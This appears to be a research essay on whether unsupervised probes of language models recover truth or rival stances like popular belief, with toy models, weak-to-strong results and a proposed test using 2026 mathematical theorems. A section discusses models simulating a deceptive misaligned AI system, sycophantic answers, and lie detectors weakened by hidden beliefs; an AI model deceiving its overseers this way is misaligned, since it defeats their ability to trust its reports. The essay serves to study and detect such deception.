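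Other evidence is mixed. Sturgeon and colleagues found that training on a persona or on bad medical advice moved the truth direction further in Llama 70B than in Qwen 8B. An implied opinion misled probes on Chinchilla 70B but not on Mistral 7B. Both comparisons are between models from different developers. Within a single family, Ying and colleagues' truth probes detected sycophantic answers equally well in the 8B and 70B base versions of Llama, and Krestnikov's false rule did about as well as the truth at every size.

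Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface details of a text, such as the presence of the word "eighty", and that larger ones represent increasingly abstract ideas, possibly including truth. What a given speaker would accept is also an abstract idea, so larger models may be better at representing both.

### Do stronger models copy their supervisors' mistakes?

A model's prediction of what a supervisor would say could also rival truth, which matters whenever people train a model on their own judgments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this by having small models stand in for people. A small model labelled a set of examples, with some mistakes, and a larger "student" learned from those labels. The student could learn the task itself or learn to predict the small model's labels, mistakes included. These two options correspond to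 the direct translator and the human simulator in the story about the diamond.

The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right. A student that agrees 80% of the time with a supervisor that is right 70% of the time must share some of the supervisor's errors. But larger students consistently copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports the same trend.

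More training made the copying worse. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, including when they contradicted the labels. They measured how much of the gap the student closed between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added reward raised the typical share closed from about 25% to nearly 80% on a set of language tasks.

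The researchers suspected that this kind of training works best when the task is already salient to the student. One sign of salience is that a model needs few examples to do the task. On seven language tasks, small models did poorly with five correct examples in the prompt, while the largest models often did about as well with five examples as with full training. Another sign is how accurately a linear probe can extract the right answers from the model. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for retraining the whole model on correct labels. Probe accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers first trained the model on the supervisor's flawed labels and then fitted a probe with correct ones, so training on the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract. The researchers didn't report whether the supervisor's errors also became easier to extract,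 so these results don't show whether truth became more prominent relative to those errors.

The supervisors in the experiment were small models, and the students had not learned to predict their text beforehand. Every base model, however, is trained to predict text written by people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so human errors may be easy for them to imitate. They think this could make the experiment's results look better than they should.

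The researchers used linear classifiers on science questions to test what happens when errors are easy to imitate. In one version, the supervisor was a classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its labels exactly. The student did barely better than the supervisor. In another version, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as accurate as the supervisor's, and the student did much better than the labels it was trained on. When they combined the two kinds of error, the student dropped the random ones and kept most of the others. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that truth had an advantage over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

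The trend toward less copying may therefore reverse when the supervisors are human. A larger student had trouble predicting the mistakes of an unfamiliar small model, but it should be better than a small student at predicting the mistakes of people whose writing it was trained on.

### Where people and the truth part ways

Truth and human belief are nearly the same on the questions researchers usually test. If a model has less knowledge than people do, its answers will hardly ever depend on which of the two it tracks. As its knowledge grows, the two will lead to different answers more often.

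Suppose people are right on 900 of 1,000 questions. A small model gets 20 of the other 100 right and gives the popular wrong answer to the remaining 80. Its answers match human belief on 980 questions, so a probe that tracks the model's answers would give almost the same results as one that tracks human belief. A larger model gets 80 of the 100 right, so its answers match human belief on 920 of the same questions. The two probes would then differ on 80 questions instead of 20.

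If the two sets of verdicts differ more often, a model benefits more from representing them separately, and researchers have more cases they can use to tell the two apart. But a method that picks the wrong set also does more damage, especially on tasks chosen because people do them badly.

The blog-post experiment tests such a task. Wen and colleagues recruited five annotators to guess the bloggers' gender. The annotators were native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, but they were right on only 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs. A model trained on ICM's labels was 79.7% accurate, compared with 80.5% for one trained on the bloggers' self-reported gender.

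These figures limit how closely the model could have been following the annotators. Out of 100 pairs, the annotators would get 60 right and the model about 80. Even if the model got all of those 60 right, it must also have got at least 20 of the other 40 right. It therefore avoided at least half of the annotators' errors, without ever seeing a correct label.

This shows that a label-free method can bring out an ability that people lack. It is weaker evidence that such a method can avoid reproducing people's mistaken beliefs. The annotators' guesses on the training pairs were close to chance, so they may not have followed any pattern that a model could represent. The model's training text also didn't repeat those guesses thousands of times, as it would a common misconception. An author's gender affects which words come next, so representing it directly helps a model predict text. A harder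 test would involve popular stereotypes about how men and women write, which do appear in training text. The accuracy figures don't show whether the model's remaining errors followed these stereotypes.

The toy model shows what would happen on such a task if belief were the stronger feature. With truth at strength 2 and belief at strength 3, lowering the share of questions that people get right from 90% to 60% reduces the correlation between the two features from 0.8 to 0.2. A question's score on the main axis changes as follows:

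$$1.04\,t + 2.56\,h \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.44\,t + 2.93\,h$$

Accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and the errors become harder to spot. In the first case, questions that people get wrong score about 1.5 along the belief direction, while questions they get right score about 3.6, so a low score is a useful warning. In the second case, the scores are about 2.5 and 3.4, so with some noise in the activations, many wrong answers would look as certain as right ones.

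### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies varies only the size of the model, with the same questions and label-free method, and measures whether the method follows the truth or a consistent rival stance. Marks and Tegmark's plots of statements about numbers meet most of these conditions, but truth displaced surface details and associations there, not a rival stance. The Gemma comparison includes a stance, that of the character Gemma plays, but Lampinen and colleagues measured the change with labelled probes. TruthfulQA includes popular errors, but ICM's accuracy on it doesn't show whether the wrong labels matched those errors.

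Mallen and colleagues have most of what is needed to test the effect of model size. Their quirky models include six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and they applied CCS and PCA to all of them. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, they scored each probe from 0 (always matches Bob's errors) to 1 (always matches the truth). Their main results average over models, so they don't show whether the scores change with size, but they have released the models and datasets, and anyone could split the scores by size.

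That would be a useful start, but Bob's errors are an imperfect substitute for popular misconceptions. The models learned his errors in a short round of extra training that was the same for every size. They learn popular misconceptions from the original training text, and a larger model may absorb more of that text. Testing this would require questions that many people get wrong, along with survey data on what they believe. The prompts would ask each question without mentioning anyone's opinion. Researchers could use Llama 3.1, which comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and test the base and post-trained versions separately.

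For each model size, researchers would first train one probe on labels for truth and another on labels for popular belief, and measure how much the activations vary along each probe's direction. These two measurements are the strengths $a$ and $b$ in the toy model, and existing studies leave out how $a/b$ changes with size. The researchers would then run CCS, PCA and ICM without labels, and count how often each method gives the true answer on questions where truth and popular belief differ.

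Results from small models would be harder to interpret, because a small model that reproduces a misconception may simply not have learned the truth. Researchers could restrict the test to questions that models of every size answer correctly when given good examples, but this would leave out the questions that only the largest model answers better than people do. It would make sense to report results for both the restricted and full sets, since the restricted set isolates salience and the full set is closer to how people would use the method.

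The same questions could then appear after a user states an opinion, or in a long conversation with a persona. Results might well differ between these settings. As models grow, truth could become more prominent relative to popular belief but less prominent relative to a role the model is playing.

### What 70-billion-parameter models can say about late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than Llama 2, Gemma 3 or any other model in these comparisons. The strongest model Wen and colleagues used, Claude 4 Sonnet, dates from 2025. They used it to judge the quality of replies and didn't measure whether any other feature in it rivals truth in prominence. Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of leading models, because the developers don't publish the weights.

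Some findings probably still apply as models get larger. Large models had much less trouble with simple negation than small ones did, and it would be surprising if the trouble came back. Stronger models should also represent what people believe at least as well as weaker ones do, since this helps them predict both text and users. A popular belief is therefore unlikely to fade as a competitor to truth just because the model represents it as false.

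Which of the two is more salient is much harder to project. Marks and Tegmark's comparison spans a tenfold range of parameters, and the Gemma comparison less than sevenfold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that truth starts at strength 3 and popular belief at strength 2, and that each tenfold increase in size multiplies truth by 1.2 and belief by 1.5:

| Size | Truth | Popular belief | Feature the method returns |
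|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 3.0 | 2.0 | Truth |
| 10 times larger | 3.6 | 3.0 | Truth |
| 100 times larger | 4.3 | 4.5 | Popular belief |

Someone who tested only the first two sizes would see perfect accuracy at both and a clearer truth direction at the second. At the third size, the truth direction would be clearer still, but the method would return popular belief. With other growth rates, a method that fails on every model up to 70 billion parameters could start to work on a larger one. Accuracy alone would not warn of either change, but measuring the strength of both features would show the gap between them closing.

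The newest models also differ from earlier ones in more than size. They have had more post-training. Post-training improved the main truth axis in Gemma 2, but in Ying and colleagues' tests on Llama, it made sycophantic answers harder for ordinary truth probes to detect. The newest models can also answer more questions that people get wrong or can't answer. Apart from the blog posts, the tests on models up to 70 billion parameters contain very few such questions.

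## Telling truth apart from other consistent stances

Even if popular belief is the strongest consistent feature in a model, truth may be the second or tenth strongest. A method that returned the ten strongest features would then include truth, though someone would still have to identify it. Collin Burns proposed this approach in 2022, when the CCS paper came out.

### Burns's plan

Researchers would first search a model for every feature that classifies statements as true or false in a logically consistent way. They would then use a little extra information to choose the feature that represents the model's own belief.

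Burns measures this information in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes/no question, which can at best halve a list of candidates, so $k$ bits can pick one candidate out of $2^k$. His usual guess is that there are two to eight candidates, and choosing among them takes one to three bits. Choosing among 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits, which he thinks would probably make little difference to the plan. By comparison, labelling 1,000 yes/no questions by hand takes 1,000 bits.

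These figures are minimums. Ten answers are enough to single out one of 1,024 candidates only if each answer rules out half of those remaining. The correct answer to "Is a penguin a bird?" rules out nothing if every candidate gives it.

### Twenty directions, perhaps one stance

To draw up the list, Burns suggested finding one consistent feature, then searching for another whose outputs don't correlate with the first's, and so on. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried something similar, using an idea from Nora Belrose. He trained 20 CCS probes one after another, requiring each probe's direction to be at right angles to all the previous ones.

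Roger used GPT-J, a base model, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second. Roger concluded that it would take at least 20 bits of information to find the direction that represents the model's beliefs. Mixtures of good probes are often good probes too, and including or leaving out each of the 20 probes gives $2^{20}$ mixtures, or about a million.

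One of the creators of CCS replied that all 20 probes might be classifying the statements the same way. Suppose every true statement has the activations (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). The three axes are at right angles, but each separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly, so probes along all three would produce the same classification.

Another of Roger's results fits this explanation. He removed from the activations the direction that runs from the average false text to the average true one, and then neither CCS nor a probe trained with labels did better than chance. In the example, removing the direction (1, 1, 1) moves every statement to the same point, so none of the three axes can distinguish them.

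The accuracy figures can't show which of them is right. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% disagree on 17% of questions if they never make the same mistake, but they could disagree on as few as 1%. Comparing their verdicts question by question would settle this. Until that is done, we know how many directions the experiment found but not how many different stances they represent, which is the number Burns's plan needs.

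Burns's own version could instead miss truth if the search finds popular belief first. If people are right about 90% of a balanced set of questions, truth has a correlation of 0.8 with popular belief, so a search for something uncorrelated with popular belief would pass over truth.

Requiring a right angle works better in the toy model, where truth has strength 2 and popular belief has strength 3. PCA's first axis follows popular belief. The second axis, at right angles to the first, gives a question the score

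$$1.71\,t - 1.56\,h.$$

This has the same sign as $t$ on every question, so the second candidate is the truth. But its score has a magnitude of only 0.15 when people are right, and 3.27 when they are wrong. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the scores, the second candidate is about 60% accurate and the first about 91%. A researcher who kept only the accurate candidates would therefore discard the one that corrects people's mistakes.

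Farquhar and his coauthors also warn that some features may appear only with a particular prompt. A list made with one prompt could then be incomplete.

### Choosing with labelled questions

Suppose the list is complete after all. It has 1,024 candidates, one of which is the truth, and each of the 1,023 rivals differs from the truth on 5% of questions. Researchers draw questions at random, find the correct answers, and cross out every candidate that gets one wrong. A rival survives one question with probability 0.95, so after $n$ questions the expected number of surviving rivals is

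$$1023 \times 0.95^n.$$

| Labelled questions | Expected surviving rivals |
|---|---|
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 150 | 0.5 |
| 225 | just under 0.01 |

Lengthening the list from eight candidates to about a million raises the number of labels needed for the same level of certainty only from 128 to 361. How often the other candidates differ from the truth matters far more. If they differ on only 1% of questions, a list of 1,024 candidates requires 1,148 labels.

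This bears on whether models represent a few stances or many, a question on which Burns disagrees with Farquhar and colleagues. A long list of stances may be hard to compile, but a few hundred good labels can shorten it quickly. The more serious obstacles concern what the labels cover.

One problem is that labels record the truth, and researchers may have no candidate that is always right. Suppose the best candidate is the model's own belief, and the model is wrong about 3% of the questions. If researchers rule out every candidate that mismatches a label, the chance that this one remains after 225 labels is about one in a thousand. They could instead rank the candidates by how many labels they match. But if the model's belief misses seven of the 225, about 120 of the 1,023 rivals will do at least as well by luck, and reliably separating it from them would take roughly 2,000 labels. Labelling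 the model's beliefs directly would avoid this, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined way to do that.

The other obstacle is that researchers can't draw from all questions at random, because they can label only those that people can answer. A rival's chance of matching every label therefore depends on how often it differs from the truth on those questions. If it never differs, the chance is $1^n$, which is 1 for any number of labels $n$. The human simulator in the story about the diamond is such a rival, so it could be wrong about 5% of all questions and still match 225,000 labels.

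Experiments give some reason to hope that probes don't usually pick out a rival like this. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on easy questions often carried over well to hard ones in their quirky models. Bob's errors weren't confined to hard questions, though, so labels on easy questions could have exposed them. They also found that standard anomaly detection algorithms could detect when a model wasn't tracking the truth, without labelled examples. Such a warning might help where researchers have no labels, since it would at least show that the model is doing something different from what it did on the questions they checked.

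Paul Christiano advised including whatever labels are available, because they can only improve the odds. But he thought that if a method needs the labels to perform well, one should probably assume it is overfitting, meaning it fits those particular examples and may fail on others.

### Questions that people can't answer

Burns would rather choose without labels. Suppose two candidates remain, one for what people believe and one for what the model believes. Researchers test both on questions that the model can answer and people can't. A prediction of what people would say should be close to 50%, because people don't know, while the model's own belief should be close to 0% or 100%. For example, on whether a newly designed protein folds into a certain shape, the candidates might give 52% and 97%. The researchers then keep the candidate with the more extreme probabilities, without needing to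 know the answers.

This test works only if people know that they don't know. Most geologists in 1930 had firm views about whether continents move, and people who say that the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem usually don't hesitate. On such questions, the candidate for popular belief is as confident as the one for the model's belief, so the test can't distinguish them. Choosing the wrong candidate also does the most harm on these questions.

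The test selects the most decided candidate, so with more than two candidates it can select the wrong one. For example, it would select an astrologer who is sure that a client will marry within the year over a well-informed model that puts the chance close to 50%.

A consistent stance that rivals truth also needn't have human limits. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to simulate the beliefs of many other agents, and have suggested that these could include an agent almost identical to the model but wrong about the claim being tested. A model might simulate such an agent because working out what would follow if one were wrong is a useful way to reason. The agent would be as confident as the model on questions beyond human knowledge.

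There is a more practical problem with reading confidence from a probe. CCS combines the scores for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, and Roger found that on new questions it often rated both versions true or both false. If both get 0.95, the combined score is

$$\frac{0.95 + (1 - 0.95)}{2} = 0.5.$$

A score near 50% can come from two confident, contradictory verdicts, so it doesn't show that a candidate is undecided in the sense that Burns's test requires. On some datasets, the loss on new questions was above 0.2, which a probe would get by assigning every text a probability of 0.4.

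### Arithmetic and political values

Canavan and colleagues tested whether existing methods become less confident on questions without a definite answer. They mixed solutions to school maths problems with claims about political values, which they had rewritten so that none could be objectively right or wrong. One claim was that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. Ideally, a method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

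They measured this with a quantity they call relative confidence. Let $G$ be the scores for the maths solutions and $P$ the scores for the political claims, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. Then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

If maths solutions score +1 or −1 equally often, and political claims score +0.2 or −0.2 equally often, the result is 0.5/0.52, or 96%. If the political claims also score +1 or −1, the result is 50%.

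On Llama 3.1 70B, every method that used no labels, or only easy ones, had a relative confidence below 60%. Some of these methods did well on the maths itself, with an AUROC above 0.8. If the political and maths scores had the same average, a relative confidence of 60% would mean that the political scores were spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores. The methods were therefore roughly as confident on political topics such as gun rights as they were on arithmetic.

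CCS failed by separating the maths claims from the political ones, a prominent division that doesn't show which claims are correct. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly reuses the model's own guesses as examples, did well on the maths but ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to Canavan and colleagues. By contrast, a probe trained with labels, and with a target of 0.5 for the political claims, behaved as intended, so Llama's activations contained enough information for a probe to treat the two kinds of claim differently.

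The mixture is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and it made the two sources unusually easy to separate. Value claims also differ from the questions Burns had in mind. His test needs questions with answers that the model knows and people don't, but nobody can look up whether gun rights are fundamental, and individual people often have firm views on such claims. Still, his test relies on a candidate's scores moving toward the middle when its source has no answer, and the scores from these methods didn't move that way.

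### An honest stance and a deceptive one

Burns also considered that a capable model might represent what a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, would say to mislead people. If that system knew as much as the model, both this stance and the model's own belief would give confident answers to questions beyond human knowledge, so confidence can't distinguish them.

Suppose researchers have found two sets of verdicts in a model, one reflecting its beliefs and the other a deceptive stance, but don't know which is which. If the model's beliefs are accurate, the deceptive verdicts are false exactly where the two sets disagree. Burns suggests that lying on purpose requires keeping track of when one is lying. The representations behind the deceptive stance should therefore make it easier to predict where the two sets disagree than the representations behind the beliefs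 do.

Suppose the two stances disagree on 50 of 1,000 questions. Researchers train one classifier to identify those 50 from the representations behind stance A, and another to identify them from the representations behind stance B. If the AUROC is 0.95 for A and 0.70 for B, then A is probably the untruthful stance. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.

The test also requires researchers to separate the representations behind A from those behind B, although both belong to one model and may share most of their activations. The lies must be deliberate, so the test wouldn't identify a sincerely mistaken stance, such as an astrologer's. The honest stance must also be worse at predicting the lies, which isn't guaranteed, because an honest observer who understands a liar well can often guess what the liar will lie about.

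Burns hypothesizes that the simulated system is aware when it lies, but says that researchers may have to force it to be aware. He also assumes that the system doesn't know about the test and so doesn't try to defeat it. He has only sketched the idea.

Ying and colleagues' work on sycophancy gives limited support to one part of the proposal. Llama's activations differed between answers it had switched to please the user and answers it had kept. But pleasing a user is much simpler than misleading people for the system's own ends. Cooney also found that current lie detectors did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

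### Theorems that experts didn't expect

To test any of these ways of choosing, researchers need questions that experts confidently got wrong and that now have reliable answers. An unusual number of these have recently come from mathematics.

Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps. In 1971, Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that about $n \log n$ would be enough, and Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, eventually found a method that achieves this. As David Harvey wrote in October 2026, mathematicians widely believed that nobody could do better. That month, OpenAI published an AI-generated method whose number of steps grows slightly more slowly. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists the new bound as

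$$n\,(\log n)^{1 - 1.6 \times 10^{-55}}.$$

The saving is far too small to matter in practice. *What AI math is like* (Buterin, 2026) calls most recent results of this kind "galactic" because they would help only with impossibly large inputs. But the size of the saving doesn't matter for testing a probe. The claim that $n \log n$ is the best possible is still false, and a model trained on text from before October 2026 will have learned mostly from people who thought it was true.

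One theorem isn't enough for a test, but there are others. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes hundreds of results that OpenAI released on a single day, and a separate result by Virginia Williams and Josh Alman that used an idea from an Anthropic model. Williams and Alman showed that a computer can check whether three numbers in a list add up to zero faster than a conjecture about half a century old had allowed. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) covers a problem that turned out to be slower to solve than expected. Many had conjectured that a computer could multiply two $n \times n$ matrices (grids of numbers) in not much more than $n^2$ steps, but the true figure is about $n^{2.25}$.

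| Question | Conjectured answer | Answer proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can two $n$-digit numbers be multiplied in fewer than about $n \log n$ steps? | No | Yes |
| Can a computer check a list of $n$ numbers for three that add up to zero in about $n^{1.9992}$ steps? | No | Yes |
| Can two $n \times n$ matrices be multiplied in not much more than $n^2$ steps? | Yes | No |

The third row matters because a probe could get the first two right by always accepting that a faster method exists. The test should also include theorems that turned out as experts expected, or a probe could pass by always contradicting the experts. Questions that divided experts would be a useful comparison, such as the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson says that many researchers doubted it before OpenAI's model proved it.

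The answers in such a test would be unusually secure, because a computer has checked some of the proofs line by line. One example is a proof that the Fourier transform, a common calculation in signal processing, needs about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ steps. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof. However, fast methods for multiplying numbers rely on the Fourier transform, as Buterin explains, so a model that guessed either the Fourier result or the multiplication result would have reason to guess the other. Researchers should count them as one item, or nearly so.

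The model must have finished training before the results came out. A model trained later will have been trained on text about them, so its representation of what experts believe will now match the truth, and we can no longer use the question to distinguish the two.

The harder requirement is evidence that the model could have known the answer. If a model from 2024 answers that $n \log n$ is the best possible, it may believe this, as the experts did. In that case, a label-free probe that returns the same answer has correctly found the model's belief, and its error doesn't show whether popular belief was more salient than truth.

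Proving the theorem unaided would be strong evidence of ability. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's model solved about 10% of the roughly 4,000 open problems it tried, using around three hours of heavy computation for each one it solved. But a model that can prove a theorem in three hours doesn't necessarily represent it as true while reading a one-sentence statement of it. Researchers could look for that representation at several points during the model's work, ideally after it has found the main steps and before it has written the conclusion. The model's written reasoning would help them find those points. According to Aaronson, readers could follow a model's path to an earlier breakthrough, in May 2026, by reading its reasoning.

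As a second check, researchers could train a probe on labelled examples of some of the theorems and test it on others that had surprised experts. If it classified 30 of 40 unrelated theorems correctly, a score that guessing would match or beat about 1 time in 900, the model would very probably have represented something about the truth that experts had missed. The researchers could then run CCS, PCA and ICM on the same questions without labels, list the candidates, and see whether Burns's criteria pick the one that matches the proofs. If the labelled probe repeated the experts' mistakes, the researchers would need a more capable model or easier theorems.

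OpenAI is best placed to run this test on the model that produced its proofs, because the older open models that outside researchers can probe are much less likely to have encoded the answers.
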